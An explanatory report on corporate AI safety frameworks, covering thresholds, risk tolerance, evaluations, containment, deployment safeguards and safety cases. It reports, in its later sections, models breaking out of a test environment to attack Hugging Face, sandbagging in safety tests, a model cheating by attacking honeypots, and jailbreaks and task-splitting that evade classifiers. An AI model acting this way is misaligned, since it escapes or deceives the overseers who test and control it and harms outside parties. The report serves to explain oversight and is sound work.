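# Corporate AI Safety Policies: What They Require and How They Are Verified

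## What is a self-declared AI safety policy?

A self-declared AI safety policy is a document in which a company sets out how it will keep its AI safe. The company writes and publishes the document itself, and in most cases can rewrite it. The most detailed examples come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such documents are generally called "safety frameworks" and address severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Deployers are organisations that use AI in their work or products, and they usually get it from someone else. They also write safety policies, mostly about everyday use.

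Journalists and companies use the word "commitment" for general pledges, operational policies and legal duties, which causes a lot of confusion. A general pledge is a statement of values. An operational policy contains tests, thresholds and actions. A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce. A company can have all three on the same subject at once.

### A general pledge: the Dumfries House Principles

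The ten Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are a general pledge. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran the confidential talks that produced the text. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities.

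Most of the headings are hard to disagree with. AI is an engine of human progress and must serve people and the environment. Those with power over it should be accountable, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Other headings concern fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, education, and the physical world as well as the digital one. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications". One is that people should have a human to appeal to when AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts.

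The heading most relevant to frontier developers, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", does not specify which dangers a company should look for before releasing a model, which tests it should run or what results should worry it. Nor does it specify who makes the final decision, or what happens if the model fails or the company releases it anyway. The guidelines do call on developers to address "potential existential risks", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), but that phrase covers everything from engineered pandemics to machines beyond human control, and it comes with no threshold.

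Ditchley's stated aim was to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not "to prescribe a regulatory system." In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, described the remaining work, which is a fair outline of an operational policy: deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing, verifying and monitoring the system, and being equipped to intervene when things go wrong.

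The status of the principles is a little unclear. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling the companies "signatories" and says it is unclear how binding the principles are. Ditchley's announcement lists participants in the drafting but no signatories. Ditchley published the principles, so its wording is probably the better guide, and it fits Thesis9's account of a voluntary text with no penalties and no body to check on the companies.

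A pledge of this kind can still be useful. Thesis9 points out that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it back at a company later. How well that works depends on how specific the principle is. If a company that welcomed the text removed every route to a human appeal, anyone could see that its conduct didn't match the text, but a lapse in "prudence" would be harder to show.

### An operational policy, and a duty to have one

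OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) is a useful contrast. The extracts below come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons among other risks, and sets capability thresholds for them, which are levels of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models for this level of ability. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how the harm could happen.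 OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

"Meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave plenty of room for judgement. But an outsider can ask OpenAI whether a given model reached "High", on what evidence, and whether the safeguards were in place on the day of release. Those questions have answers, even if the company keeps some private.

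A law can require a developer to have a self-declared safety policy without specifying what the policy says. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes their approach to matters such as thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must have thresholds and keep to them, but they still choose where to set them.

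### How the frameworks came about

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release. They kept these commitments unevenly. The commitments were more specific than the Dumfries House Principles, but they contained no thresholds, so a company could not use them to decide when a test result should delay a launch.

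That same year, METR introduced the idea that filled this gap. A company would state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for them, and tie its safeguards to the results. In its simplest form, this is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will have Y in place before going any further. The idea is attractive because a company can sign up to it without settling how dangerous AI is in general or how soon the danger will arrive. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024.

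Later that May, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of its comparison, identifies only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the sixteen as having released detailed policies beforehand. The rest promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The commitments were therefore a general pledge to write an operational policy, and it was unusually easy to check whether each company had published one by the deadline.

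Four more companies joined after the summit. Lawmakers then made part of the voluntary practice mandatory, through Senate Bill 53 in California and through the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models in the European Union. Companies have continued to make voluntary promises as well. In September 2026, leading developers agreed to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House.

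### What the frameworks contain, and who has one

By December 2025, when METR last updated its comparison, twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Several, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks.

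| Element | What it means | Policies that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The company states how capable a model must be, in a dangerous field, before stronger safeguards become necessary. | 9 |
| Model weight security | The company protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | The company limits access to the model, or changes how it behaves, so that users cannot exploit its dangerous abilities. | 12 |
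| Conditions for halting deployment | The company will not release a model, or will withdraw it, if the right safeguards are not ready. | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | The company will stop building a model if the right safeguards are not ready. | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, so that the results do not understate the danger. | 7 |
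| Timing and frequency of evaluations | The company fixes when it will test, for example during training, before release and afterwards. | 9 |
| Accountability | People inside or outside the company oversee whether staff carry out the policy. | 12 |
| Updating | The company explains how it will revise the policy. | 12 |

Six of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have policies with all nine elements, while Cohere's has four. Every policy covers oversight and updating, but fewer include the elements that could prevent a product launch, such as conditions for halting. These counts record only whether an element is present and don't measure its strength. METR's definition of accountability includes "intentions" to set up oversight, so a plan to look into outside review can count the same as a working committee.

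The companies also focus on different dangers. The most often cited are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Cohere's framework is largely about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Those are serious harms, but Cohere's "frontier" framework does not deal with catastrophe.

Eight of the twenty Seoul companies were missing from METR's list in December 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The list also did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, Chinese developers of leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which had not joined the Seoul commitments. The list is now a year old. A company missing from it may have published a policy since, or may have an unpublished one.

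### Hazard, risk, safeguard, audit

The frameworks borrow much of their vocabulary from safety engineering. Suppose a model could teach a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen. That ability is a hazard, a possible source of harm. Risk combines the hazard with how likely it is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. Suppose analysts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone will use the model to start an outbreak. The company then adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The filter is a safeguard, any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. If it stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the residual risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. Somebody then has to decide whether that falls within the company's risk tolerance, the most risk the company says it will accept.

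These figures are much harder to estimate in real cases. Attackers look for ways around a filter, so its success rate in a test may not last, and nobody has a good record of past AI-assisted outbreaks to base the first figure on.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In the example, evaluators might first measure how much the model helps novices with laboratory work, and later try to trick it into answering despite the filter. In an audit, someone from outside the company examines its claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. An auditor here might ask for the test records and check whether the evaluators finished before the release date and tested the model that the company released.

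### Adequate, or merely followed?

Assessing a safety policy involves two questions, whether the policy is adequate and whether the company complies with it. A policy is adequate if following it fully would keep the risk low enough. A company complies if it does what it committed to do. A company can comply fully with a weak policy, and a company that violates a demanding policy can still run less risk than its competitors.

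Compliance and adequacy call for different evidence. Compliance can mostly be checked from records, such as who ran which test, on what date, and who approved the release. Judging adequacy requires arguing about questions such as whether a threshold sits below the point of real danger, or how long a filter would hold up against determined attackers. Experts with full access to the same records could still disagree about those questions.

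Thresholds that make compliance easier to check can be worse measures of danger. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a numerical score. A score is easy to check, but it may be a poor measure of the danger that people care about. Microsoft describes its risk levels in words and argues in its framework that this allows flexibility while the science is young. Such descriptions may track the danger better, but an outsider would find it harder to show that Microsoft had misjudged a model.

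All twelve policies have terms for updating them, as expected given how fast the models change. But in many cases, a company that is about to miss one of its own requirements can amend the requirement. The company would then comply with the new version, which might not be adequate, so a claim that it "follows its safety policy" means little without the version and the date.

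## How does a company analyse the risks of its AI?

The outbreak example above assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. Most of the work in risk analysis goes into producing a figure like that, or deciding what to do without one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the steps, which it adapts from methods used in nuclear power and aviation. A company identifies the risks, models how each could lead to harm, and decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses indicators and thresholds, tests the model, and compares the results with the thresholds. Frontier developers do most of this, but they tend to leave out the decision about how much risk is acceptable, or to state it too vaguely to measure.

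### Identifying risks and modelling them

A company can take known risks from published research. Campos and colleagues say it should exclude one only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the company justifies the exclusion in writing. To find unknown risks, they recommend open-ended red teaming, in which people probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. They give the example of a model that can read very long documents, which might help with dangerous biology by using papers the user supplies, even if it learned little about the subject in training. An analysis of only what the model learned in training would miss this risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the reason for looking early: some harms could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little room to learn from mistakes.

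Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework, that a risk must meet for OpenAI to fully track it. There must be a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

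These criteria exclude some risks before any testing starts. OpenAI dropped persuasion from this version of the framework because it did not meet them. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of "research categories", which have no capability thresholds, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The measurability criterion is a little awkward, since a danger can be serious and still lack a good test. OpenAI does assess some of these risks in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

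The company then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an ability could turn into harm. Nuclear engineers draw event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace a disaster back to its possible causes. AI developers can break a scenario down in a similar way. OpenAI's biological tests follow five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testers can then measure how much the model helps at each stage, and analysts can estimate how often an attacker would still fail there.

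Estimating the probability of each stage is harder. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates and revise them after each round, once they have seen the group's answers. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The company could then test its model on that task and use the result to estimate the risk of a real attack.

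### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A risk tolerance ideally sets a maximum probability for harm of a given severity over a period of time. In a well-known example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Severity is often hard to quantify for AI, so Campos and colleagues would accept a tolerance that sets a maximum probability for a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

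They argue that regulators should set this level through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, because the public bears the risk. When they wrote in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. Two months later, OpenAI defined the severity of harm it considers severe, but gave no probability in its accompanying promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, recommends that developers make a strong argument that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model, but it does not put a number on that increase either.

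Both companies still have a risk tolerance in practice, because each time they release a model, they accept whatever risk remains. Outsiders can't tell how large the companies think that risk is.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues propose that companies measure two kinds of indicator instead. A key risk indicator is a sign of how large a risk is, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attempts to trick the model that fail. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the company can't achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

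Campos and colleagues illustrate the pairing with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The capability thresholds in companies' frameworks are risk indicators of this type, though most describe an ability rather than give a score. Campos and colleagues also want companies to watch indicators outside the laboratory, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models.

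The tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on each other, so choosing any two determines the third. In principle, a company would choose a tolerance, see how capable its model is, and build safeguards to match. Campos and colleagues think practice often differs because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. The strength of those safeguards is more or less fixed, so a developer can mainly adjust how capable a model it builds.

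### An invented example: attacks on hospitals

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt ten serious cyberattacks on hospitals each year, and each succeeds with probability 0.0001. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. With help from an unprotected AI model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, so the expected number rises to 0.01 a year. The model therefore adds 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 expected successful attacks a year.

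The company has decided that its model may add at most 0.001 attacks a year. If *A* is the added risk without safeguards and *T* is the tolerance, the safeguards must remove at least 1 − *T*/*A* of the added risk. Here *A* is 0.009 and *T* is 0.001, so the safeguards must remove about 89%. The risk indicator is the aided success rate, and the control indicator is the share of added risk that the safeguards remove, with a threshold of 89%.

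Now suppose the analysts underestimated the aided success rate, and it is really 0.01. The unprotected model adds 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099 attacks a year, and the safeguards must remove about 99% of that. They can now let through only about 1% of the added risk, instead of 11%. A company that had built its safeguards to remove 89% would add 0.011 attacks a year, eleven times its tolerance, while recording that it had met its target.

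The number of attempts matters just as much. If the model makes attacks so easy that criminals try a hundred times a year, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the added risk is again 0.099 and the requirement is again 99%. An analyst who measured only how much the model improves a single attack would miss this added risk.

The company in the example can also work backward from its safeguards. If the best available safeguards remove only half of the added risk, the company can tolerate an aided success rate of at most 0.0003. A more capable model would exceed the tolerance even with those safeguards, so it would have to wait.

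A company that is unsure of an input should therefore assume the worst plausible value. If its experts think the aided success rate is between 0.001 and 0.01, 99% is the safer target. The company should also say what it is comparing its model with. The calculation above compares a world with the model to a world with no such help. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, the company could argue that its own adds almost no risk. Each company might be right about its own model, yet together they could raise the total risk to ten times what it was before any of them sold one.

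### How Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds

The two documents cover overlapping dangers but categorise them differently. A model is "misaligned" if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Domain | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. |
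| New chemical and biological weapons | The model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold. | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: see the Astra case below. |
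| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. | High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |
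| Misaligned models | The model has enough autonomy, access and capacity for deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. | No capability threshold. Related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, are research categories. |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on cyberattacks. A model that could break into almost any well-defended system would reach OpenAI's highest level, but that ability alone would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic says that its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it handles other risks elsewhere, such as in its usage policy. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has no threshold for misalignment, but it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category can also carry out long tasks on its own.

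It is hard to write a usable threshold for automated research, and Anthropic admits that its own, doubling the rate of progress, "has proven difficult to operationalize". In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress increases effective scale ninefold (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently). Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it added that the threshold measures the overall pace of progress. If AI tools did much of the research but progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The same situation could cross OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on how much help its researchers get.

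Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at the two companies. OpenAI requires safeguards at each level. Anthropic used to do something similar. The first version of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

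OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. The company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Running the tests and judging the results

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The panel also considers how reliable the tests are, so the scores alone don't settle the decision.

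Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped relying on them and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Under the 2026 policy, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and provides extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

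Campos and colleagues recommend that a company do as much of its risk analysis as possible before the final training run. It can model the risks, set its risk tolerance and choose the thresholds without the finished model, and it can forecast roughly how capable that model will be. A company that leaves this work until the end has to do it under the pressure of a release date.

### A real assessment: OpenAI's Astra

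OpenAI's assessment of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows how a company applies a written threshold to a model and publishes the result. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

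On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

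OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

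Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that let it run commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with safeguards it judged sufficient.

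The finding seems well supported, and a company has little to gain from overstating a danger that obliges it to do more work. But someone still had to judge whether the evidence met the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples come from browsers and one operating system. The post also gives no score that separates High from Critical.

The same is true of the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate is a control indicator, but the post does not say what rate would have been too low. Refusal rates don't translate directly into risk removed, since an attacker can try again after a refusal and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals. Even if they did, 91.5% would be enough in the first version of the hospital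 example and far too little in the second. Readers have to trust OpenAI's overall judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why test results can mislead

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy. It acknowledged, in an entry still in its update log, Anthropic (2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning before answering and taking the best of several attempts. These techniques can make a large difference. For example, a model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time, and a hacker who can see whether an attack worked has good reason to keep trying. Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

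OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating what a model can do by testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. Even so, it treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Someone may find a better way to use a model months after its release, even if the developer changes nothing.

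Tests also become less useful over time. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger one, and as the ExploitBench case shows, a high score may partly reflect contamination, meaning that the model has already seen some of the answers. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is and poor elicitation makes it look safer, so a company can't correct for both by adding a fixed margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin between the models it tested and the danger level, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later dropped the figure because its methods could not confidently predict how much more capable a scaled-up model would be.

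When a company's tests become too easy for its models, it may no longer be able to show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated research, but it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. That was probably the right response, because if a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is safer to assume that it has. OpenAI did something similar when it acted on Astra before it was sure.

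The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently in a safety test than in real conditions. OpenAI calls a model's ability and tendency to do this "sandbagging". Under its framework, the company can either find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

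This matters most for tests of what a model tends to do. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks alongside "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the honeypots as bait, and either would produce the same score. Campos and colleagues conclude that once a model is capable enough, the developer needs positive evidence that it is safe, not just a failure to find problems. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide this evidence with high confidence for large language models.

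### Can companies set numerical tolerances yet?

Campos and colleagues think companies should start setting numerical limits on risk now. Without a stated limit, they argue, risk can rise gradually as models improve and safeguards fall behind, without anyone having to decide that it has gone too far. A number would also let outsiders see how much risk a company accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adopts their scheme, including a risk tolerance that combines probability and severity.

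Anthropic takes the opposite view in its policy, at least for now. The company says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will then make the model safe. It has also found lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low and lets developers decide how to make it. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this approach, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

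The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Campos and colleagues concede that it is still hard to connect a model's abilities to an amount of real-world risk, and that doing this properly will take further advances. Aviation regulators can compare their limit with the record of a great many flights. AI developers have no such record, so a company could easily publish a tolerance of 0.001 attacks a year and have no reliable way to show that it was staying within that limit.

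That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for the remaining risk, but a weaker reason not to publish a tolerance. In the hospital example, the company simply chose the tolerance. The difficulty was in estimating the aided success rate, which was uncertain by a factor of ten. If a company published both its tolerance and the range for that rate, other experts could see which assumption its decision depended on and debate it. A policy that uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" instead relies on the same assumption without stating it.

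## Which safeguards do the policies require, and who decides that they are enough?

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model has to reduce the risk and then decide whether it has done enough. Containment protects the model's weights from theft and limits what people and models can do inside the company. Deployment measures limit what outside users can do with the model. Assurance uses evidence to show that these safeguards are strong enough.

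### Containment

Stealing a model's weights defeats most other safeguards, because the thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to give engineers only temporary access to the weights, and to require a justification, another employee's approval and a hardware security key. It also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs.

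The security a company needs depends on which attackers it is trying to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard, ASL-3, has to withstand. It argued that the biological risk at that level came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to find a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model past its safeguards) than to steal the weights. Anthropic recommends much stronger security across the industry for models that could automate research, though it doesn't promise to follow these recommendations alone. It says developers should reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and should guard against malicious employees, including the chief executive.

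Safeguards also have to keep a model inside the environment where it runs. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed. Code written by a model now has to run in a more strongly isolated environment, and OpenAI designed its networks so that a single breach should not give a model access to the internet.

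OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system finds a serious problem. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

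### Deployment measures

The most basic deployment measure is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers then add classifiers, separate models that look for signs of misuse. In the design Anthropic described in 2024, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another rescores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can intervene before the model finishes. Then, in a slower check, a lightweight model scans conversations and sends suspicious ones to a stronger model. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, staff retrain the classifiers against it.

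Several layers of safeguards can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail in different ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusal training and a filter each let through 10% of dangerous requests when tested separately. If their failures are independent, together they let through 1%. But if the same tricks tend to work against both, so that half of the requests that get past the training also get past the filter, the total is 5%. A company that tested each layer separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the failures by a factor of five.

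Account monitoring can limit repeated attempts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time. If OpenAI banned the account after three attempts, that chance would fall to about 23%, as long as the attacker couldn't open another account. OpenAI therefore suggests measuring both how often the model refuses and how many accounts its testers can create without being detected.

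A company can also vary the safeguards by user. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, because a vaccine researcher may have good reasons to ask about pathogens. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to secure their own software. This kind of staged access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model brought a practical gain in finding them.

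On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless question triggers a safeguard can still get an answer, so Anthropic can make the safeguards more sensitive than ones that refuse outright. The safeguards still have to detect dangerous requests, and an attacker might try to split a task into pieces that each look harmless.

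Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic deserves credit for holding the product back anyway. But without a threshold, the policy also had no test of when the safeguards would be good enough for general release.

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, although in this case the threshold did require safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

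### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the residual risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists claims that can be used in such an argument. To show that malicious users won't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It needs at least one of these claims for every plausible route to harm it knows of. A different set of claims covers a misaligned model, which might cause harm without any malicious user. For example, OpenAI could argue that the model isn't capable of acting alone, or that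 its overseers would catch it. To test this second claim, staff can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the overseers catch it.

The results go into a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with its safeguards, describes how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI's process also calls for an "efficacy threshold", or minimum level of performance, for each safeguard. OpenAI did not include this figure in its post about Astra. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. This is useful because it gives staff specific conditions to watch for after release.

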